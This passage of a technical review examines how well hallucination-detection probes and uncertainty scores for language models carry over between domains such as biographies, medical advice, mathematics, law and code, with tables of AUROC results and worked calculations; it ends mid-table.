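The entity labels that Obeso and colleagues released would be enough for a first test. One could run two of their five models on the same answers, fit a map between the models' activations on unlabelled text, move the linear probe, and compare its span-max AUROC with that of a probe trained on the second network. Their LoRA probes would be much harder to move because they also depend on matrices added throughout the first network.

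## From general knowledge and biographies to medical advice and mathematics

A probe applied to the model it was trained on works in the same activation space, but it can still fail when the subject changes. The direction that separates real birthplaces from invented ones may not separate correct drug doses from wrong ones. The evidence conflicts. The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues lost almost no performance on medical questions, while answer-level probes in another experiment fell close to chance on unfamiliar datasets. The figures below are span-level unless stated otherwise.

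### Biographies

The narrowest collection is HalluEntity, which Yeh and colleagues made from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies come from FActScore, a 2023 dataset containing the separate statements in each biography and the results of checking them against the person's Wikipedia page. GPT-4o mapped these results onto the words of each biography, and the researchers checked and corrected its labels. HalluEntity has 18,785 labelled units, about 120 per biography, and 15 percent of them are hallucinated.

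In the biographies in HalluEntity, the hallucination rate is 36 percent for numbers and 31 percent for proper nouns, but only 13 percent for people's names, probably because the prompt already supplied the subject's name. The rate also rises within a sentence, from 9 percent in the first six words to 36 percent in the last six. A detector trained only on biographies could learn that people's names are usually correct, and then miss invented author names in an answer full of references.

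HalluEntity labels every unit, including words such as "is" and "in", which makes its AUROCs hard to interpret. Suppose a text has 60 function words, all correct, and 40 content words, 15 of them wrong. A detector that scores every function word zero and every content word at random uses no information about the facts. But each wrong word outranks all 60 function words and, on average, half of the 25 correct content words, so the AUROC is 72.5/85, or 0.85. The area under the precision-recall curve is much lower, at about 15/40, or 0.38.

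Focus, the best of the five uncertainty scores that Yeh and colleagues tested, had an AUROC of 0.78 and a precision-recall area of 0.40 with Llama-3-8B. It considers only keywords, and the researchers found that it often flags correct names. A fair part of its AUROC therefore probably comes from excluding words that can't be wrong. Plain token likelihood, which has no keyword filter, had an AUROC of 0.57.

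Obeso and colleagues score only the entities that their annotator marked, so this shortcut wouldn't help their probes much. They took the idea of entity-level labels from HalluEntity but report no scores on its biographies.

*Enoki* (2026) presents a method that extracts facts from a text and verifies them one by one, and compares it on the biographies with detectors fine-tuned on other collections. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.72 after training on RAGTruth and 0.67 after training on PsiloQA, a question-answering collection with marked spans. Qwen3-8B did slightly better after training on PsiloQA (0.71) than on RAGTruth (0.69). GPT-5.2 scored 0.78 with a prompt and without fine-tuning, and the best version of Enoki scored 0.80.

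Focus also needs no training, and its score of 0.78 is higher than that of any of the fine-tuned detectors. The two papers may combine token scores differently, so small gaps between their results mean little. Still, training on documents or question answering gave no visible advantage on biographies.

### What the broader prompts contain

LongFact, the public prompt set that Obeso and colleagues started with, covers a much wider range of topics. According to *HalluLens* (2025), there are 38, mainly from the social sciences, the humanities and STEM. Some prompts ask about concepts within a topic and others about particular objects.

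Obeso and colleagues found that these prompts often drew vague answers, which was one reason they wrote LongFact++. Its narrow topics come from law, medicine, the natural sciences, engineering, history, geography, and arts and culture. Its biography prompts come from FActScore, as do the texts in HalluEntity. HalluEntity would therefore be a weak test of transfer for these probes, because the type of text would be the same and some of the people might be too.

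The LongFact++ half of the test set draws equally on medical, legal, citation and biography prompts, and the training pool contains all four kinds. The LoRA probes' AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93 on this half therefore measure how well the probes handle new questions in familiar fields. They don't measure how well a detector trained without legal text would handle it, and the paper doesn't report a separate score for the legal prompts.

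The training data also covered medicine. The description in *HalluLens* doesn't make clear whether LongFact includes medical questions, but LongFact++ clearly does. If the seven fields in LongFact++ have equal shares, roughly 1,000 of the 8,000 long training answers from each Llama model were medical.

### Medical advice

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 conversations between a model and either a layperson or a health professional. Obeso and colleagues used it only for testing. They dropped multi-turn conversations, non-English conversations and explicit refusals, which left about 2,000 per model, and they tested on 1,500. The same annotator labelled the entities.

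The table gives AUROCs for the two Llama models. The last two columns show the best of three uncertainty scores: perplexity, token entropy, and semantic entropy, which measures how much ten sampled continuations differ in meaning.

| Test set | In training? | Linear 8B | Linear 70B | LoRA 8B | LoRA 70B | Best uncertainty score 8B | Best uncertainty score 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Yes | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.760 | 0.714 |
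| HealthBench | No | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.665 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.918 | 0.948 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.938 | 0.842 |
| MATH (answer-level) | No | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.852 | 0.793 |

All four probes scored within 0.01 of their LongFact results when tested on HealthBench. Recall at a 10 percent false positive rate was also similar, with the LoRA probes reaching 0.68 and 0.71 on HealthBench, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 on LongFact.

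On HealthBench, the best uncertainty score fell by 0.10 for the 8B model and by 0.07 for the 70B model, which suggests that an easier dataset isn't hiding a loss in the probes' performance. Medical answers seem to be harder for scores based on the model's uncertainty, while the probes used information that those scores don't capture.

Equal AUROC on two datasets doesn't mean that the probes lost nothing by changing subject. Checking this would require comparing them with a probe trained on labelled HealthBench answers, which might reach an AUROC of 0.93, but the paper doesn't include one.

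HealthBench also changes fairly little besides the source of the questions. The generator, the annotator, its instructions and the long free-text format all stayed the same, and many of the errors were of the same kind. When asked about collagen for arthritis, Llama-3.1-8B listed studies by year and journal, with the dose and duration of each. The citation prompts in LongFact++ produce the same kinds of entity, so a probe that has learned to catch invented references has to learn little more to catch them in a medical answer.

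Some medical errors are not entities. Obeso and colleagues describe a woman with mania three days after giving birth, for whom Llama-3.3-70B suggested 600 to 900 milligrams of lithium a day, which they say is too low for acute mania. The model also wrote that lithium is generally considered compatible with breastfeeding. An annotator can mark the dose as a wrong quantity. The breastfeeding error is harder to pin to a span because the drug and the practice are both real and only the relation between them is wrong. The annotator sometimes marks the whole clause instead. But a warning that the answer leaves out can't be marked, and an AUROC of 0.9 on marked entities doesn't measure whether the advice is safe.

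Filtering out longer conversations also matters here because it removed the multi-turn medical consultations that the paper cites as a reason for building such detectors.

Liang and Wang found a similar result with their probes on a frozen Qwen-2.5-7B. At a 10 percent false positive rate, the linear probe had a recall of 0.69 on long general answers and 0.74 on HealthBench. The small neural network had 0.70 and 0.77. This is weak support, because the generator changed along with the subject and the AUROC column in the same table is suspect.

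### Mathematics

MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is further from the training data. LongFact++ includes prompts for facts about the natural sciences and engineering, but none that require the model to solve a problem. Solutions also contain few names, dates or citations.

Because there were no marked entities to score, Obeso and colleagues scored whole solutions. Each Llama model wrote one solution to each of 500 problems, and a language model judged whether the final answer was right. The probe scores each token, and a solution's score is the highest of its token scores, so these figures are answer-level.

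Semantic entropy, the best uncertainty score, had an AUROC of 0.852 on the 8B model's solutions, compared with 0.845 for the linear probe and 0.885 for the LoRA probe. On the 70B model's solutions it fell to 0.793, and both probes did clearly better. If a quarter of the 500 solutions are wrong, an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the LoRA probe's lead of 0.03 on the 8B model may be noise, but the lead of 0.08 on the 70B model is probably real. Semantic entropy also requires generating ten more complete solutions to every problem, while a linear probe adds almost no computation to generating one.

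The adapters helped less here than on long text. For the 70B model they raised AUROC by only 0.011, and recall at a 10 percent false positive rate fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

Scoring a whole solution by its highest token score gives longer solutions more chances to score high. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of a stray high score, a 200-token solution has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and an 800-token solution has a 55 percent chance. Hard problems tend to need long solutions, and models get them wrong more often, so a probe that detects nothing about the mathematics could still score above 0.5.

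Solution length probably doesn't explain most of the result. Perplexity and token entropy also take the maximum over the solution, so they have the same advantage, but the better of the two reached only 0.78 on each model, about 0.10 below the LoRA probes. A comparison with solution length alone would show how much of the 0.88 comes from length.

The result also doesn't show that the probe can find the mistake. The probe could give a low score to a line with a sign error and a high score to a harmless number elsewhere in the solution. The solution as a whole would then get a high score, and because its final answer is wrong, the evaluation would count this as a success. Testing whether the probe locates errors would require solutions with a label for each step.

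An entity probe may work on mathematics because its training data includes quantities as an entity type, and a solution ends in a number. A probe that has learned what hidden states look like when the model writes a figure it has no good basis for could apply this to a final answer without following the reasoning. That would still be useful, but it is a narrower ability than the general sense of correctness that Obeso and colleagues suggest as a possibility and say needs further study.

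### Short answers and long answers

TriviaQA was part of the training mix for the two Llama models, so the high scores in the table are not transfer results. The test set is also easier than ordinary trivia. It includes only questions that the model got right in all five sampled answers or wrong in all five, which removes the borderline cases. On the 8B model's answers, plain token entropy reached 0.938 and beat the linear probe.

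Linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B transferred better from long answers to short trivia answers than the reverse. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long answers.

Long answers contain many of the things found in trivia answers, such as names, dates and places. A trivia answer contains a single fact with almost nothing before it, so it can't teach a probe how hidden states change after the model has written fifty facts or made an error. Simpler methods also have difficulty with long text. The Llama models' yes-or-no judgements of their own answers had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but were poor on long text.

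Part of the 0.10 gap may come from the labels. The trivia labels come from a reference answer, while the labels on long text come from an annotator that wrongly flags some correct entities. A probe trained on the annotator's labels can learn to repeat some of these errors, which the test then counts as correct, while a probe trained on trivia has no such advantage. Scoring both probes against human labels on a sample of the long answers would show whether the gap shrinks.

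Liang and Wang found much worse transfer from long answers to short ones. Their linear probe's recall at a 10 percent false positive rate dropped from 0.69 on long answers to 0.17 on trivia, though their neural network's recall stayed at 0.69. These results are hard to interpret because Liang and Wang report an AUROC of 0.30 for perplexity on trivia answers by Llama-3.1-8B, far worse than guessing, while Obeso and colleagues got 0.90 for perplexity on trivia answers by the same model. The two groups must be measuring different things. Liang and Wang evaluate at the token level, and if that includes ordinary words, it could explain some of the difference.

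There is one more test on short answers, and it looks less favourable than TriviaQA. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions that was not in the training mix. Obeso and colleagues let each model answer while a LoRA probe checked every token, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as a score passed 0.5. They report how often each model attempted an answer and how often the attempts were right, with and without the probe. If the probe changed nothing else, one can work out from these figures which answers it stopped:

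| Model | Attempted answers that were right, without the probe | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 86% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28% | 83% | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19% | 80% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9% | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 87% | 71% |

The probes separated right answers from wrong ones, but they also stopped about half or more of the right answers. The probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 83 percent of the wrong answers at a false positive rate of 55 percent. A stricter threshold could not catch more, so its recall at a 10 percent false positive rate on SimpleQA is at most 0.83, compared with 0.95 for the LoRA probe on TriviaQA.

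Some of this gap comes from the questions. The filtered TriviaQA set has no half-known answers, and SimpleQA is hard enough that even the best of these models got most of its attempts wrong. The probes in this experiment also had the stronger penalty for changing the model's text, although that penalty barely reduced performance on long answers. Either way, the TriviaQA figure is too optimistic as a guide to short factual questions in general.

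### Two datasets for training, one for testing

Mrykhin and Malykh ran a stricter test of domain transfer and got much worse results, all measured at the answer level. They trained each detector on two of three datasets and tested it on the third. The datasets were TriviaQA, GSM8K (mathematics problems) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). Gemma 3 12B served as both the generator and the detector model. One detector was a linear probe on the hidden state of a single token, and the other was their Prompt Embedding Probe, with its added input vectors.

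To give a sense of what is achievable on each dataset, the table also includes results for linear probes on the three Qwen3 models, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Test dataset | Linear probe, other two in training | Prompt Embedding Probe, other two in training | Linear probes on Qwen3, same dataset in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 | 0.755 to 0.766 |
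| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.514 to 0.737 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.704 to 0.821 |

The MedQA results are barely distinguishable from guessing. The test set has 1,273 questions, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.016. MedQA is also hard without transfer, at least for the smallest Qwen3 model. The other two rows show a real loss, though its size is uncertain because the Qwen3 figures come from other models.

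The added vectors gave the detector more freedom to fit its training data but did not reliably help on new data. They raised AUROC by 0.08 on TriviaQA and lowered it by 0.05 on GSM8K. Mrykhin and Malykh treat only the TriviaQA improvement as clearly meaningful, and suggest that all the scores are poor because the datasets differ so much in answer format and type of error.

### Why the two experiments disagree

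Subject matter can't be the main reason AUROCs differ between datasets, because they also differ widely within medicine and within mathematics. They are 0.86 to 0.91 on HealthBench but 0.51 to 0.53 on MedQA, and 0.85 to 0.89 on MATH but 0.52 to 0.57 on GSM8K.

The HealthBench result is easier to explain because its answers resemble the training answers. A MedQA answer picks an option from a list, unlike a short trivia answer or a worked solution. The difference between MATH and GSM8K is harder to explain. In both, the model solves problems step by step, the label depends on the final answer, and the detector saw no mathematics problems in training. The type of probe can't explain the difference, because a plain linear probe scored 0.85 in one experiment and 0.57 in the other.

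The answer format is a natural suspect, but it has to work in a particular way. Suppose the only effect of a new format is to add the same vector c to every hidden state. The probe's sum then changes from w·h to

w·(h + c) = w·h + w·c

and every answer in the new dataset moves up or down by the same amount. Their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. A shift like this would ruin the threshold and leave the ranking alone. To bring AUROC down to 0.5, the change of format must either alter the direction that separates right from wrong or mislead the probe during training.

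When the training data combines two datasets with different error rates, a probe can score well in training just by recognising which dataset a text comes from, as with the business descriptions in RAGTruth. This is easy when one dataset contains short names and texts in the other end in "Final answer" and a number, but it doesn't help the probe detect errors in a third dataset.

Long-form training data leaves much less room for this shortcut. A single biography in HalluEntity has about 120 units, most of them right and some wrong, all in the same style and from the same prompt. A probe can't tell the right units from the wrong ones by style, so it has to use something about the entity itself. The training data of Obeso and colleagues also spans about a thousand narrow topics, and the main Llama probes were trained on text from five models.

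The probes also score different tokens. Mrykhin and Malykh score one position near the end of the answer, which may hold part of a name in a trivia answer or part of a number in a GSM8K answer. Obeso and colleagues score every token and keep the highest score, so their probe doesn't depend on the signal being in a fixed place. This difference probably explains less on GSM8K than it would on free text, because the model is instructed to put the number that matters at the end.

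The kind of error seems to matter less than one might expect. A detector trained on errors such as wrong dates scored 0.85 on MATH, where the errors include slips in algebra. Solution length may explain part of that score, as noted above. GSM8K solutions may vary less in length, and Mrykhin and Malykh score a single token, so their detector gains nothing from a long solution. The true disagreement could therefore be somewhat smaller than the gap between 0.85 and 0.57.

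The best explanation seems to be training on varied texts that each contain many right and wrong facts, but nobody has tested this directly. The most informative experiment would train one probe on TriviaQA and MedQA and another on the released LongFact annotations, using the same network, then have both score the same GSM8K solutions at the same token. If the second probe did far better, the training data would be responsible. If both stayed near 0.55, the likelier cause would be the choice of token or taking the maximum over the solution. Probes that score single claims, which Mrykhin and Malykh credit to Han and colleagues (2025), would be a useful third case because they get several labels from each text without anyone having to mark entities.

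## Six subject areas, from law to code: where detectors fail to carry over

The entity probes that held up on HealthBench and MATH were trained on thousands of long answers, some about medicine and law. A detector trained on one narrow dataset usually loses far more performance when the subject changes. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* on six subjects and five language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The figures below are answer-level unless stated otherwise.

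### Choosing the neurons

Most of the probes discussed so far take a hidden state as input. Vaddi and Vaddi use single neurons instead. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which turns the hidden state into thousands of separate values, called neurons. Each neuron also has a fixed vector, and the network multiplies the vector by the neuron's value and adds the result to the hidden state. A neuron's score is

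CETT = (value of the neuron) × (length of its vector)

A neuron with a value of 0.5 and a vector of length 4 scores 2, as does one with a value of 2 and a vector of length 1. The score measures how strongly the neuron changes the hidden state.

These models have several hundred thousand neurons each. For each domain, Vaddi and Vaddi fit a logistic regression to the scores of all the neurons, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty). The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with nonzero weights are the "hallucination neurons". Gao and colleagues (2025), who devised the procedure, found that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons were enough to predict its errors on general-knowledge questions.

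The selection is only moderately stable. When Vaddi and Vaddi repeated it with other random seeds, 47 percent of the neurons chosen in either of two runs were chosen in both, which means the runs shared about 64 percent of their neurons if they chose equally many. There are far more neurons than training questions (at most 1,000 per domain), so many neurons probably carry the same information and the penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily.

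The neurons also don't seem to cause the errors. Setting them to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by even less. Neither change was statistically significant.

### Six domains and what counts as an error

The researchers gave each model up to 1,000 questions per domain and labelled an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match the dataset's answer.

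| Domain | Dataset | What the model does | What counts as a "hallucination" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | Answers a trivia question in free text | A wrong answer, which may be invented |
| Law | CaseHOLD | Picks a court's holding from five options | The wrong option |
| Finance | FinancialPhraseBank | Labels the sentiment of a sentence | The wrong one of three labels |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Answers a school science question with four options | The wrong option |
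| Moral reasoning | ETHICS | Judges whether an action is acceptable | A judgement that differs from the dataset's |
| Code | Devign | Decides whether a piece of code has a vulnerability | The wrong one of two labels |

Only TriviaQA lets a model invent an answer. In the other five domains, the model picks from a fixed list, so a "hallucination" is a wrong classification. For example, few people would call it a hallucination to label a neutral sentence about a company as positive. The legal domain contains no invented court cases, which are the legal hallucinations a user would worry about most.

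### The six-by-six matrix

The table shows each classifier's AUROC on each domain, averaged over the five models. Rows are training domains and columns are test domains.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
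| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The mean is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Code adds little to either mean, since even a classifier trained on code barely beats guessing on it. The gap appeared in all five models and ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. It did not grow or shrink steadily with model size, but a range of 3 to 8 billion parameters is too narrow to show much about the effect of size.

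Scores for individual pairs of training and test domains are much less certain than the averages, because the test sets contain only 26 to 264 answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier trained on trivia did better on moral judgements than the one trained on moral judgements (0.876 versus 0.805), but that test had only 26 answers. In a separate robustness check, Llama's within-domain AUROC for finance was 0.662, compared with 0.890 in the main results. The averages were nearly the same in the two evaluations (0.783 and about 0.793), so the overall gap is reliable.

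Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each kind of knowledge involves its own set of hallucination neurons. A simpler possible explanation for the results on the five classification tasks is that the classifier learns which answer the model chose.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 sentences and calls 400 of them positive, and half of those labels are wrong. Of its 600 other labels, 60 are wrong. "Positive" then accounts for 200 of the 260 wrong labels and 200 of the 740 right ones. A detector that flags every "positive" has an AUROC of 0.75, close to the 0.811 in the table, but it uses no information about why a label is wrong and would be useless on code.

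A classifier that has learned to flag particular answers could also score an AUROC below 0.5 in a new domain. A classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements in Nemotron-Mini-4B, which is too low to be chance even with 66 test answers. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret such cases as interference, where neurons that predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. But the AUROC would also fall below 0.5 if the classifier had learned to flag "yes" and the model's "yes" answers were mostly right in the moral dataset. Testing a detector that sees only the chosen answer would show how much of the within-domain AUROC comes from the answer itself.

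Transfer was best between law and science, at 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions, and in Mistral-7B it reached 0.873 and 0.845. Without the law and science pair, the average across domains falls from 0.563 to 0.553. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the pair transfers well because both subjects require structured logical inference. The law and science datasets are also the only two with multiple-choice questions, so a classifier could carry over what it learned about how a model behaves when it is unsure which option to pick.

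A question's format affects the model's neurons, so differences between neurons don't necessarily go deeper than differences in format, as the researchers argue they do because neurons belong to the model's internal computation. One could ask the same ARC questions with and without the answer options, then test a classifier trained on one version on the other. If its performance dropped as much as it does between law and finance, the subject would matter less than the matrix suggests.

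### The mean shift

The matrix shows how much a detector loses, while the geometry of hidden states helps to explain why. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, study the difference between two averages:

δ = (average hidden state of wrong answers) − (average hidden state of right answers)

This vector is the mean shift. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The datasets were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two sets of dialogues, FaithDial and the dialogue part of HaluEval. Each model processed prepared right and wrong answers instead of generating its own, and the probe used the hidden state of the last token.

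Scoring an answer only by its position along δ gave a mean AUROC of 0.834, while a logistic regression on the full hidden state reached 0.952. A small neural network did no better than the logistic regression, so the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is nearly linear in this setting.

Lee and colleagues also report that detection drops to chance (0.499) once they remove the direction δ from the hidden states. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing δ gives the two classes the same average. A logistic regression then fits best with all its weights at zero, so it would drop to chance whatever the signal was. The comparison of 0.834 with 0.952 is more informative. It shows that most of the signal lies along δ, but that a probe gains a lot by also accounting for how the hidden states scatter around their averages.

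The direction of δ was only weakly similar between datasets. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Across the three models and three pairs of datasets, the absolute cosine was between 0.075 and 0.154, compared with about 0.013 for random directions.

### What a small cosine does to a probe

An idealised case shows how much such an angle matters. Suppose that the hidden states of wrong answers in the new dataset form one cluster and those of right answers form another. Both clusters have standard deviation σ in every direction, and their centres are d·σ apart. A probe trained on another dataset scores answers along a direction at angle θ to the line between the centres.

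Along the probe's direction, the centres are only d·σ·cosθ apart. Take one random wrong answer and one random right one. The difference between their scores has mean d·σ·cosθ and standard deviation √2·σ, because both answers vary. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d·cosθ/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With d = 2, the results are:

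| cosθ | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.15 | 0.42 |

The two clusters are equally far apart in every row, so a probe trained on the new dataset would always reach 0.92. The old probe does badly only because it scores answers along the wrong direction. The published cosines are absolute values, so some of the real angles could belong in the last row.

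Lee and colleagues measured an average separation d of 1.52 along δ. With that value, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.86 for an aligned probe, near the 0.834 they observed, and about 0.55 at their average cosine of 0.116. The cosine alone can't predict transfer precisely, because real clusters aren't round and a trained probe doesn't point exactly along δ. Across six transfers between datasets, they found a correlation of 0.86 between the cosine and the AUROC without retraining. Transfers in both directions between two datasets have the same cosine, so the correlation comes from only three pairs of datasets.

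This problem resembles the mismatch of coordinates between two networks, except that the network stays the same and only the direction separating correct from incorrect output changes.

### Different kinds of error, or different datasets?

The low cosines have two possible causes. A model may go wrong in different ways on different tasks, for instance by lacking a fact or by exaggerating what a source supports, and each kind of error may have its own direction. Or the directions may reflect how each dataset was made, including its prompt format, labelling rules and style of wrong answers.

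To decide between them, Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories. The mean shifts of the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.849, about seven times the average between datasets. They take this as evidence that the shifts differ between datasets because the datasets contain different kinds of error, while the two halves share one kind.

However, the second explanation predicts the same result. Both halves have the same prompt format and labels, and their answers come from the same source, so their directions would match even if δ contained only dataset artefacts. A better test would change one factor at a time, by comparing two kinds of error within one dataset, or one kind of error in two formats.

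The researchers rule out some artefacts. Answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.511 to 0.610, and correcting for it changed their results by at most 0.003. Moving the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B along δ made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, and removing δ made it more truthful. That suggests δ is related to truth within that dataset, though not that it would mean the same elsewhere.

Another of their tests supports the artefact explanation. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write its own answers to TruthfulQA and scored them along the direction found with the prepared answers. The AUROC was 0.477, and the cosine between the old and new directions was −0.095. The questions were the same, so a change of subject can't explain the failure. The model's own mistakes may differ in kind from the prepared ones, but the origin of the text clearly matters a great deal, as it did for the Grounding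 Probe on HaluEval's summaries.

Labels from the new dataset help only partly. Even with 500 of these labels, Mistral-7B probes transferred between the three datasets averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The source dataset made little difference. On HaluEval, probes scored 0.746 after training on TruthfulQA and 0.742 after training on FaithDial. Most of the transferred probes' performance may therefore come from the 500 new labels, and a probe trained on those labels alone might do as well.

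### Features that hold up better

Giving the probe less information about the dataset can reduce the loss. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changed one design choice at a time, using 19 kinds of probe input, five language models and seven datasets. The datasets cover short-answer questions, true-or-false statements and multiple-choice questions.

Linear probes on plain hidden states or attention patterns were hard to beat on the dataset they were trained on. Their AUROC fell on other datasets, most of all when the task changed as well. It fell less in the move from trivia to science questions with the same short-answer format than in the move to multiple choice. This fits the suspicion that the matrix of Vaddi and Vaddi measures a change of format as well as subject.

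Plain hidden states mostly lost their lead under transfer, and more compact inputs, such as the lookback ratio, held up better. The lookback ratio compares how much the model attends to the supplied text with how much it attends to its own output. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and some almost certainly reflect the topic or format, which a probe can exploit in training. A few attention ratios give the probe less of this to exploit, but they also carry less information about the error.

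More flexible probes, in the form of small neural networks, sometimes helped on the original dataset, mainly with weak inputs, but generally lowered the AUROC on a new one. The input vectors that Mrykhin and Malykh added were similarly unreliable on unfamiliar datasets.

The AUROC levelled off at about 128 to 256 labelled examples, so retraining a probe for a new subject may take only a few hundred labels. The 0.703 that Lee and colleagues got with 500 labels seems less encouraging, but the highest AUROC their probes could reach was much higher, and the two groups used different data.

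The quality of the labels mattered more. Srey and colleagues checked 100 answers per dataset by hand. On SciQ, a set of science questions, labels based on word overlap with the reference answer (Rouge-L) agreed with the human labels 55 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for labels from a language model. A probe trained on the overlap labels would partly learn whether an answer is worded like the reference, which may not help on another dataset. Vaddi and Vaddi also used string matching, which is fine for option letters but riskier for trivia.

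The prompt can also change the signal within a single subject area. Srey and colleagues found that asking the model to reason before answering lowered the AUROC of most probes on both multiple-choice datasets. In the neuron experiment, however, step-by-step prompts raised the average from 0.783 to 0.806, and Mistral-7B's score on trivia rose from 0.824 to 0.995. That near-perfect score looks suspicious, and one possible cause is that string matching rejects some long answers for their form, which a classifier could easily learn to spot.

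Two other detectors also lost less than one might expect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a classifier that perturbs the model and uses its responses as input. Trained on TriviaQA and tested without changes on DROP, a reading-comprehension set, it had an average AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 over three models, with a range from about 0.61 for Llama to 0.85 for Mistral. *FLaG* (2026), which treats errors as a mixture of several hidden types, reports that transfer didn't collapse between TriviaQA and a question-answering set with a different answer format.

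### Asking follow-up questions

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, measure how the detector's score changes during a conversation. After the model answers a question, they prompt it with follow-up questions until the conversation has 20 turns. A small neural classifier on the hidden states (known as SAPLMA), trained on one dataset, gives each turn a score s. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this sequence:

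SpikeScore = max over k of |s₍ₖ₊₁₎ − 2·sₖ + s₍ₖ₋₁₎|

If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, the bend at the third turn is 0.2 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.3, so SpikeScore is 1.3. Scores that rise steadily, such as 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, give 0. SpikeScore relies on the idea that a model that starts with a false answer tends to contradict itself when someone questions it, which makes the scores jump.

This explains why the method might transfer. If an unfamiliar subject raises every turn's score by the same amount c, the changes cancel (c − 2c + c = 0) and SpikeScore stays the same. The classifier's scores can therefore be too high or too low overall, as long as they react to a change of position.

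The researchers trained each detector on one of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and two kinds of mathematics. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the six choices of training dataset.

| Method | Trained on labels? | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | Yes | 0.564 |
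| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.576 |
| InterrogateLLM | No | 0.702 |
| PRISM | Yes, designed for transfer | 0.703 |
| ICR Probe | Yes, designed for transfer | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | Yes | 0.786 |

The ordinary probes did about as badly as the neuron classifiers, and an untrained method did much better than either. For a subject without labelled data, an untrained detector may therefore be safer than a probe trained on another subject. SpikeScore improved the same SAPLMA classifier by 0.21. On the two smaller models tested, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, its lead over ICR Probe was at most 0.01.

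In a further test, detectors were trained on CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, and tested on questions answered with retrieved documents. On RAGTruth, SpikeScore reached 0.815 with Llama-3.1-8B and SAPLMA reached 0.601.

The paper also gives a theoretical lower bound on AUROC of 0.775, based on three regularities the researchers observed. Wrong answers have on average more than twice the SpikeScore of right ones, the standard deviation for wrong answers is at most 2.5 times that for right answers, and the standard deviation for right answers is at most a fifth of their average. If right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between a wrong and a right answer averages more than 1, and its variance is at most 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.29. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, which is the AUROC, is then at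 least 1/(1 + 0.29), or 0.775.

The bound is correct if its premises hold, but the researchers checked those premises on the same six datasets, so it can't guarantee the result on a seventh. The premises may also be only approximately true, because training on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA or Belebele gave AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.772 with Llama-3.1-8B, slightly below the bound. However, these figures average results from separate test sets, while the theorem pools the sets.

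The main cost is time, since the model has to write about 19 extra responses to check a single answer.

### Training on many datasets

CH-Wang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their probes might have learned quirks of the one or two tasks they were trained on. In that case, training on a mixture of many tasks might bring out a signal they all share, if one exists.

The mean-shift geometry allows a rough estimate of how much this could help. Suppose the directions of any two datasets have a cosine of 0.15, all positive. Each direction then consists of a part common to all datasets and a part of its own. A probe that averages the directions of k datasets cancels more and more of the separate parts, and its cosine with a new dataset is

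cosθ = 0.15·k / √(k + 0.15·k·(k − 1))

With round clusters and d = 2 as before, this gives:

| Training datasets | cosθ with a new dataset | AUROC |
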